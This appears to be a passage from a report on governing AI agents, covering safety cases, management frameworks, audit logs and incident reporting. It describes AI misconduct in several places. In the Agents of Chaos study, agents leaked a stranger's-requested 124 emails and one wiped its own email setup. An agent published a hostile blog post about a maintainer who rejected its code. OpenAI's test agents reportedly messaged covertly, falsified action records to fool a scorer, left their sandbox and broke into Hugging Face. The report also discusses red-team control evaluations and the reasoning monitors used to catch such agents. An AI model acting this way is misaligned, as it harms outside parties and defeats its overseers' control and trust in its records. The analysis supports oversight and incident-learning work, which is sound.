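Several researchers have tried to write safety cases for advanced AI anyway. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: the system can't cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system could cause one but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The complaints agent is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the first two arguments also work for smaller harms. The company could argue that the agent has no access to customers' addresses, or that an outside control would stop it from sending them.

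*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) works out the argument from inability for cyberattacks. The developer describes how a model could help someone carry out an attack, chooses test tasks that represent the necessary skills, and shows that the model fails them. An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require knowing what the model would choose to do. But it no longer holds once a model can do the tasks, and it is wrong to begin with if the model could already do them and the testers didn't find the right way to get it to.

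*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) deals with an agent that might be able to cause harm, using the example of an agent inside an AI company that might try to smuggle out confidential data. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds a version of the agent that does its best to steal data in a test environment, while the company's monitoring tries to catch it. The safety case needs three claims: the red team drew out the model's full ability to steal data, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company was cautious in predicting the real risk from the results.

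The argument depends most on the claim about the red team. Suppose the monitoring catches all 300 of the red team's attempts. If those attempts were a random sample of future attacks, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of future attacks would succeed. But attackers don't choose their methods at random, and they need only one that works. The 300 failures may mean that the controls are strong, or that the red team didn't think of an attack that would work, just as the testers of the delivery robot never thought of lying down.

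Touzet and colleagues make the broader criticism that safety cases don't set out to cover every important way a system could do harm, or to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. They want developers to model these risks separately and use the results in the safety case. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the estimated risk with a limit set in advance. This would have helped with the Nimrod, where people began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe, but it would not produce reliable probabilities for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

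The company can make a more modest safety case if it follows the example of the hydrogen ship and puts conventional software between the agent and the payment system. Suppose this software refuses any refund above £50, allows only one refund per customer, and caps total refunds at £2,000 a day. Engineers can test these rules in the usual way, and if the agent can't change them, it can't lose more than £2,000 a day through refunds, however badly it behaves. The company can't write a similar rule for the agent's emails, because no simple program can tell whether a reply to an angry customer is true.

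## Management frameworks written for software agents

If a shop limits its software agent's refunds to £50, somebody has to choose that figure, notice if an engineer removes the limit during a test, and read complaints about emails that no simple rule can check. Several organisations have published frameworks for how companies should divide up this work when they use software agents, and Singapore's is among the most detailed.

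### Singapore's framework, applied to a shop

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026, after more than 60 companies commented on the first version. The framework's four parts cover limiting risk in advance, making humans accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing users. Suppose an online shoe shop wants to follow it for a complaints agent like the one discussed earlier, which answers customers' emails and pays refunds.

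The shop should first ask whether an agent suits the job, because a fixed program may do it better. IMDA lists factors that make an error more damaging, such as access to sensitive data, and factors that make an error more likely, such as a complex task or contact with outside systems. The refund agent has several of these risk factors. It can see customers' addresses, it makes payments, and any stranger can send it a message with hidden instructions. But shoes are fairly cheap, so one wrong refund costs the shop little.

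The framework describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The shoe shop could let its agent pay refunds of up to £50, have it prepare larger ones for a person to approve, and never let it change the bank account that receives a refund.

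It can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. The company can change a password again, but if an intruder tricked the agent into the reset, nobody can undo what the intruder read in the meantime. A reviewer checks only a sample of resets afterwards.

IMDA also wants every agent to have its own identity, kept in a central register and tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If the shop's agent logged in as the manager, the records would show that the manager had paid every refund. An agent acting for an employee should have no more authority than the employee does. If a sales assistant can refund at most £100, the same limit applies to any agent acting for her.

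The second part of the framework divides the duties among four groups. Senior managers decide what staff may use agents for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams look for ways to attack them, and the employees who use them report problems. IMDA lets senior managers decide how disputes reach them and, unlike aviation, doesn't ask for a single accountable executive. PwC Singapore came closer to this when it named an owner for an agent that drafts reports, who remains accountable for how people use the agent. In a small business, the manager may hold all these roles, with nobody to check her work.

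Humans should approve serious or irreversible actions, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Version 1.5 therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how long they take. A low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping or of a good agent, and a manager can't tell which from the rate alone.

The shop could find out by planting errors. Suppose Priya, who approves the larger refunds, rightly rejects 24 of them in a month. During the same month the manager slips 20 deliberately wrong requests into her queue, and she catches 12, or 60%. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the agent made about

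24 / 0.6 = 40

errors, and 16 of them got past her. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, but it tells the manager far more than the rejection rate does.

For technical controls, IMDA prefers limits built into the system to instructions in the agent's prompt. Payment software that rejects refunds above £50 is a stronger control than telling the agent not to exceed that amount. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, has gone further with an agent that runs its payroll. Before each month's run, the head of HR issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent can use and the most it can pay out. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details, so an attacker who took complete control of the agent could not steal them from it.

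Before launch, the shop should test whether the agent finishes its tasks, follows policy, uses the right tools and handles errors. It should repeat each test because the same request can produce different behaviour. Google and several Singapore agencies ran such trials on agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, often included irrelevant personal details that it was supposed to leave out. The testers looked for the explanation in the agent's logged reasoning, although IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent does.

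After launch, the shop should release the agent gradually, keep logs that nobody can delete, and review the risks again if the supplier replaces the underlying model. Testing each agent separately can miss problems between agents. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks refunds above a certain amount to protect revenue. A shop with both might promise a customer an £80 refund and then refuse to pay it, even though both agents worked as designed. Only someone in charge of both agents could be expected to fix this.

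The last part of the framework concerns users. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, and which human to contact if it goes wrong. Employees need training, and enough practice to process refunds by hand when the agent doesn't work.

IMDA suggests telling users what their own responsibilities are, such as double-checking everything the agent tells them. This recommendation seems unfair to customers. A programmer who uses a coding agent can do this, but a customer who asks how long she has to return a pair of boots is asking because she doesn't know, and the shop is in a much better position to check the answer than she is.

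The framework offers little evidence that following it makes agents safer. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and another company says its agent cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. None of the companies compares the number of harmful errors before and after it adopted the controls. Their accounts show that companies can follow the advice, but the companies chose what to report.

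### How the other frameworks differ

Singapore's framework is guidance, so the shop breaks no law by ignoring it. The country's Personal Data Protection Act binds the shop anyway. Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that under proposed guidelines the organisation deploying a system would bear the main responsibility for making it comply with the Act. (A separate IMDA discussion paper considers who should be legally responsible for the harm agents do, without reaching firm conclusions.)

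ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system resembles a safety management system but also covers other effects of AI on people, such as unfair treatment. An organisation following the standard must adopt a policy, assign roles, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. An outside body can then certify the management system, usually for three years with annual checks.

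A certificate confirms that the organisation's management system meets the standard, not that the refund agent is safe. The shop decides which of its activities the certificate covers. The standard predates most of today's agents and has no controls specifically for them.

In February 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. It adapts an older framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The Berkeley profile covers agents that work against their operators in more detail than Singapore's framework does, for instance by giving themselves extra access, copying themselves or resisting shutdown. Much of this is probably unnecessary for the shoe shop, but the company that trained the underlying model has to address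 it.

NIST announced its own AI Agent Standards Initiative the same month. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the initiative's priorities as agents' identity, authorisation and security. Standards in these areas would help the shop establish which agent sent a message and what it had permission to do, but they wouldn't specify who in the shop has to act on that information.

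The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is much more exact about who inside a developer holds which duty. It divides responsibility for severe, large-scale risks into four parts and describes an allocation that would be acceptable:

- A committee of the board oversees how the company manages the risks.
- The executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research, own them and manage the response to serious incidents.
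- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not be in charge of research or product development.
- Somebody such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

The company must also give these people enough resources and must not retaliate against staff who raise concerns. Under rules like these, the Uber manager who warned about poorly trained safety drivers in 2018 would at least have known whose job it was to respond. These duties come from the code's chapter on safety and security, which covers only the most capable models, so they may apply to the shop's supplier but not to the shop. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models.

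| Framework | Is it binding? | Can outsiders audit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | They can check many of its recommendations, but it comes with no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if a contract or law requires it | Yes, certification bodies do so |
| Berkeley profile | No | As with Singapore's framework |
| NIST's agent initiative | No | It started with priorities for future standards, so there was nothing to audit against |
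| EU code of practice | Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to meet binding duties in the AI Act | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |

### Agents with email accounts

Shapira and Wendler's study gives some idea of what these frameworks have to prevent. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make six agents misbehave in a laboratory, but the agents had working email accounts and a shared Discord server. Each agent had an owner with authority over it and ran day and night on its own virtual machine, where it could run almost any command and even rewrite its own instructions. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

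One researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the password secret. She then asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it wiped its own email setup, with her approval but not its owner's. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

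Another researcher told Ash that he urgently needed some information and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him a file with the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full contents of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number from one of its owner's emails when asked for it directly, but supplied the number along with bank details when asked for the whole email.

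Shapira and colleagues found that the agents did most of what anyone asked, as long as it did not look obviously harmful, even when it did not benefit their owners. Whether the person asking had any authority made little difference, partly because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message in the same form, as text. The owner's authority was established mainly by those instructions, and the mail software did not enforce it. A name displayed on Discord also doesn't prove who is typing.

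Shapira and colleagues also put the agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, which means that they could carry out limited tasks but could not reliably tell when to hand over to a human. A new employee asked by a stranger for 124 of her boss's emails would probably check with the boss first, because she would know that the emails were his and that she would have to explain herself later. The agents had owners in the sense that somebody administered them, but very little in the setup made them behave as if they had to answer to that person.

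The study doesn't measure how often agents fail. The researchers looked for single examples of each weakness, and they gave the agents more freedom than a careful company would. The software was at an early stage and often broke down. The agents also resisted some attacks, for example by refusing to help with a forged email. Newer models may resist more.

There are remedies besides a better model. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw is to use several agents with narrow tasks instead of a single powerful one, and to have the system enforce human approval. If Ash's mail software had required approval from the verified owner before releasing emails, the 124 records would have stayed private whatever the stranger said. The shoe shop has to deal with strangers, but its order system can restrict each customer to her own orders. City Developments, another company in the framework, had testers check a similar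 restriction on an internal agent. They logged in as seven users and asked indirect questions about parts of the business those users weren't allowed to see.

### The rejected contribution

A case from February 2026 shows what can happen when outsiders don't know who owns an agent. Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An OpenClaw agent with an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, submitted a change meant to make part of the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected it because the project had set the task aside for human beginners. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and drew on details of his past work. It later posted an apology.

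An anonymous person eventually came forward as the agent's operator. This person claimed to have supervised it very little and not to have told it to write the post, but nobody can verify these claims. The operator released the agent's instructions, which encouraged it to have strong opinions and not to back down. Under GitHub's terms, whoever sets up an automated account is responsible for what it does, but Shambaugh had no way of finding out who that was.

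Open-source projects have been writing rules about AI for several years. Six of them had these policies by the first half of 2026:

| Project | Policy |
|---|---|
| Gentoo | Bans contributions made with the help of AI language tools |
| NetBSD | Presumes that AI-generated code has copyright problems and requires written approval for it |
| QEMU | Declines contributions that include AI-generated content |
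| Fedora | Allows help from AI, but the contributor remains fully accountable |
| Linux kernel | Allows help from AI, but only a human can sign the statement that the code may legally be used |
| LLVM | Requires a human to review AI-generated work, and bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval |

Most of these policies are written for a person who submits code, perhaps after using AI to write it. That person can sign a statement, answer a reviewer's questions and lose colleagues' trust by lying. LLVM's policy deals most directly with an agent that submits code without a person involved, but the project can only exclude the agent, and its operator can open another account the next day.

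IMDA's recommendation to tie each agent to a person or department would have helped Shambaugh if the register had been open to him. But the framework is written for organisations, and this agent seems to have belonged to a private individual with no product team or board. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code would not have reached this person either. A rule that applied to GitHub, or to the company supplying the language model, might have.

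### An outside review of a developer

Large developers have the staff to follow such frameworks, but it is less clear whether outsiders can check their work. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. One section covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section supports its assessment with eight claims, much like a safety case. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment affecting their behaviour generally, and that safeguards would probably prevent some other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The section also includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is not an independent opinion.

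METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared because of examples missing from the public version.

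Anthropic and its reviewers reached the same verdict on July's models for different reasons, and the reasons matter more for the next models. If the risk was low because the models lacked certain abilities, the verdict becomes less reassuring with each more capable model, whereas if it was low because the safeguards worked, the reassurance might last longer. An internal audit that recorded only whether the conclusion was acceptable would have missed the most important point, which is why the risk was judged to be low.

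Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. METR disclosed this, but if a company vetoed a review, there might be no published disclosure.

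In November METR reviewed another section of the same report, on AI systems that automate AI research, with much more access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This time Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. After reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) published its original and updated assessments in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outside reviewers can therefore get a company to correct its documents, at least if the company has agreed to the review.

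### Paperwork

Critics say that management frameworks certify paperwork. A company can have an AI policy, a risk register and proof that everyone attended the training, and its agent can still send one customer's address to another. Auditors who check only that documents exist won't notice such an error. Kroll and colleagues made a similar complaint about risk management in older industries. A certificate may even do harm if it leads customers or managers to stop asking questions.

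The usual reply is that other ways of dealing with harm depend on these records. A company can't report an incident properly if it kept no logs, and a court can't easily decide who was careless without knowing who removed the spending limit. Latham & Watkins also considers clear records important while the law on agents remains unsettled. Assigned duties can also change what people are to blame for, since Priya's manager can no longer say she didn't know once she has seen that 16 bad refunds get through each month.

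The critics are right that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove a particular agent is safe, and it was never claimed to. But their objection is much weaker against the parts of these frameworks that change what an agent can do. A payment system that rejects a £51 payment limits the agent whether or not anyone has written a policy about it. The reply to the critics is strongest where somebody needs to trace an act back to a person, as Shambaugh did. It is weaker for logs in general, because an agent can produce thousands of pages a day, and a log that nobody reads at the time helps only after the damage is done.

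Much therefore depends on what an auditor does during a visit. She could read the shop's refund policy, or she could email the agent a complaint containing a hidden instruction to pay £500 and see whether it pays. She could ask who last changed the £50 limit and note how long the shop takes to find out. She could ask Priya's manager how many planted errors Priya caught last month. If the manager has never planted any, the shop doesn't yet know whether its human approval works.

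## Incident reporting, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

For an organisation to learn from a failure, somebody must record what happened and report it to a person who can act. That person then finds out why it happened, corrects the cause and warns others who face the same danger. Mara's airline did all of this after she reported the fault in the take-off tablet. The process fails easily because nobody can investigate an event they haven't heard about. In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed the company's agents doing things they weren't allowed to do, and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

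### What a log has to show

Suppose the shoe shop's log shows that a £500 refund left the account at 14:05. Programmers keep logs like this mainly to find bugs, and the log may not prove which agent wrote an entry or whether any entries are missing. Once money is at stake, the shop and its suppliers have reasons to dispute the log.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a stricter record for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each message in it contains:

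- the sender
- the content
- the earlier messages that the sender was acting on
- the change that the message was supposed to bring about
- a digital signature, which shows that nobody else wrote or altered the message

The system seals the messages in batches, so later changes leave a trace. An auditor can start from the refund and follow the references back, message by message, to the person who set the task. This works only if the record also includes that person's instruction.

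Audita then estimates how much each party contributed to the harm. It first discards messages that had no effect on the outcome. It then looks for a set of messages *X* that would all have had to be different to prevent the harm, while another set *W* stayed as it was. Everyone with a message in *X* gets a degree of responsibility of

ρ = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|),

where |*X*| and |*W*| are the numbers of messages in each set. If a party belongs to several such sets, its highest score counts.

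Suppose two of the shop's agents each wrongly ordered the same £500 refund, and either order would have been enough to cause the payment. Preventing the payment would have required changing both orders, so each agent scores 1/2. A supervising agent was supposed to halt any refund above £50 but didn't. Audita treats a missing halt like a message, and a halt would have prevented the payment by itself, so the supervising agent scores 1. The scores add up to 2 because, unlike the scores in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, they aren't shares of a whole.

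A high score doesn't establish fault. For example, a malicious agent could follow the rule "do harm if the innocent agent sends its usual message; otherwise behave", which would make the innocent agent's message a cause of the harm. Audita therefore reports separately which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. It labels a party culpable only if that party breached a duty and the breach made a difference. Du and Chen intend the result to inform human and legal judgement, not replace it.

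Earlier methods mostly ask an AI model to read the log and name a culprit. On one benchmark, the best of them picked the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Du and Chen report that Audita's error was about a third of a standard AI judge's on teams of language models solving school maths problems. On test cases they based on real robot accidents, Audita exactly recovered the responsibility they had built into each case. It assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas the AI judges always blamed someone, and forged records did not change its verdicts. These results are encouraging, but Du and Chen designed both the method and the test cases, and real-world accidents have no built-in answer to check the verdicts against.

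The guarantees also depend on three assumptions that OpenAI's agents would put in doubt: investigators can rerun the software exactly as it ran before, the agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key.

### Who has to report, and how soon

In the EU, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that an incident can count even if it happens before release. The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises. Counsel Stack reproduces the text of California's law, SB 53.

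| Place | What happened | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The Commission and national authorities | 2 days |
| EU | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | The same | 5 days |
| EU | A death | The same | 10 days |
| EU | Other serious harm, such as to health or property | The same | 15 days |
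| California | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California | An incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

An EU report must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and what the company has done about it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

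California sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they include loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident (*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

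NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation collects reports of near misses like Mara's from the people who were there. The AI rules, by contrast, mostly require companies to report serious harm to a government. Near misses appear in an EU report only if they seem connected to a serious incident that has already happened.

California has something closer to the aviation scheme. Members of the public can submit reports confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. But other companies may learn little from these submissions. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and that the state will start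 publishing a summary in 2027. By contrast, NASA publishes lessons about particular mistakes, which pilots can read and avoid repeating.

### From May to July at OpenAI

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training and testing several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe what happened and show who knew what.

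| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left one another messages on an internal service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent doing this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put the service out of action, and responders found that it had been compromised | Leaders of the security response, who did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
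| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI does not name who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody |
| 19–20 July | An alert led investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | The security team |

After testing resumed, the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. The agents were trying to get a good score on the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

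The security team responded to the July incident by taking the damaged service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, reporting a flaw in the software to the company that makes it. This is the normal procedure when engineers find a security flaw. The discovery that agents were sending each other messages was stranger, and OpenAI later acknowledged that behaviour like this doesn't fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents. The people who understood that agents were communicating were evidently not the people deciding how to respond.

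Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible partly because they had also attacked its own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

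### Who told the public

Lawfare reports that Hugging Face had also told law enforcement. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. It told Fortune (2026) that it would investigate with outside advisers, supervised by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and publish a technical report. It presented some findings at a security conference on 5 August and published the report on 26 August. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's account.

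OpenAI was not required to publish this much, as Platformer points out. It may not have had to tell a regulator either. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for better rules on sharing information. Nobody died or was injured, and no known loss comes near California's billion-dollar threshold. It is less clear whether the provision on deception applies. Many agents looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, but they did so to fool an automated scorer during a test of hacking ability. Lawyers could disagree about whether that test was designed to bring out such behaviour.

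An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found out. The point about institutions seems right, but OpenAI could not have counted on keeping this incident quiet, since Hugging Face had detected the attack and had a clue to its origin. A smaller victim with no security team might never have noticed the attack.

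Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* describes three in which Anthropic's model Claude got into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but Irregular, a company that helped run them, had misconfigured them, and Claude had real internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems in tests before release. Anthropic's case shows how an outside supplier can undo a developer's precautions. It also suggests that these disclosures encouraged one another, as incident sharing is meant to do, although each came after the harm.

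The European Commission may now examine whether the companies had assessed the risks properly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. One of the two models involved in OpenAI's case, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, which complicates the company's position. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

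### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the activity was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused.

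The reviewers took no payment and said that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and the review's scope was narrow. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July and excluded the warnings during training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. The reviewers could explain how the agents worked together, but not why OpenAI had allowed the tests to resume. After the crash in Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB examined Uber's staffing, supervision and safety culture.

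OpenAI gave the three reviewers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. If all three had worked on all six days they spent at OpenAI, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues caught errors in the model's analysis and acknowledged that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

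Most of the transcripts were also missing small parts, and more than 7% contained actions that the agents had falsified, though the only falsifications the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the collection of messages, but couldn't rule it out.

Audita's sealed record would have made some later tampering easier to detect, but it would not have solved the whole problem. The agents communicated through a channel nobody had set up for them, which breaks the assumption that all influence passes through the record. They also used other people's credentials, and an auditor could trust the signatures only if the signing keys had been kept where the agents couldn't reach them. The reviewers could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had locked it away, a sensible precaution that prevented the kind of replay Audita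 uses to check its conclusions.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* emphasises that the review was never meant to be a full investigation of root causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Arnold and Llerena go further, calling for a federal agency to investigate AI companies, as Common Dreams reports. An agency could ask for the messages staff exchanged before the tests resumed, which a company may be reluctant to show to outside reviewers it has invited.

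### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and shut down the research model responsible for most of the attack. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. It then paused some training of models intended for release. Its largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold in late August.

Before the incident, OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in which the attack began. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this kind of training or in tests.

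For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI is also specifying which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

More false alarms will interrupt research as a result. If a pause costs *c* and an attack would cost *h*, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is greater than *c*/*h*. If a pause costs $100,000 and an attack would cost $20 million, staff should pause when more than one alert in 200 is real, even if almost all the pauses feel like a waste of time. Staff will find this rule hard to follow after a year without a real attack.

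OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early warnings. Its report explains the technical failures in far more detail than the staff's decisions. It doesn't explain what the team that saw the agents' activity in May did about it, or why the on-call staff in June thought the test could continue. Another company could copy OpenAI's new monitoring from the report, but would learn much less about how early warnings can fail to prevent an incident.

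### Whether the warnings had become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed all seven astronauts aboard. Engineers had seen and documented damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before the last launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that launching was unsafe, when others should have had to prove that it was safe.

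In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way, and cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence of the danger. They describe four mechanisms: pressure to keep production moving, false reassurance from past success, organisational divisions that stop information from reaching the people who need it, and the weakening of independent oversight.

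Divisions between teams fit OpenAI's case best. One team had seen the agents' activity in May and on-call staff had identified it in June, yet the leaders of the July response did not understand its importance, which could happen without anyone hiding information.

The evidence of false reassurance is weaker. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using an internal service in a way nobody had intended, and they let the test continue. That resembles NASA's decisions about the seals, but NASA accepted the damage repeatedly over several years, whereas the attack came only about six weeks after the May observation. Staff also can't have got used to a warning if they didn't understand what it meant.

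Cheating may have become routine. OpenAI says that models commonly find unintended ways to get high scores, and that it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Staff who had seen hundreds of agents cheat might have regarded the ones that broke into Hugging Face as a few more. That would be a case of normalisation, but OpenAI would have to publish its earlier alerts, and the reasons staff gave for dismissing them, before anyone could confirm it.

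There is also no proof of production pressure. Tests resumed two days after OpenAI opened a security incident, which seems quick, but the tests were meant to measure danger, and OpenAI doesn't explain the timing. No outside body was checking these tests, so there was little independent oversight to weaken.

Barkett and colleagues chose their main historical cases, which also include Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in disaster. Many organisations have busy managers and teams that don't talk to each other, and most of them never have a disaster, so the theory is more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to predict accidents.

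### Whether a safety management system would have caught it in May

A good safety management system would have given the May team somewhere to send its observation and made someone responsible for reading it. An analyst who then looked for similar events, as the one at Mara's airline did, would probably have found the messages that other agents had been leaving since 12 May, while there were still about six weeks left to act.

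Agents had obtained internet access they weren't supposed to have, so a safety control had failed. The analyst would not have needed to predict an attack on another company to recognize this. In aviation, such a failure would be worth investigating even if nothing bad had followed.

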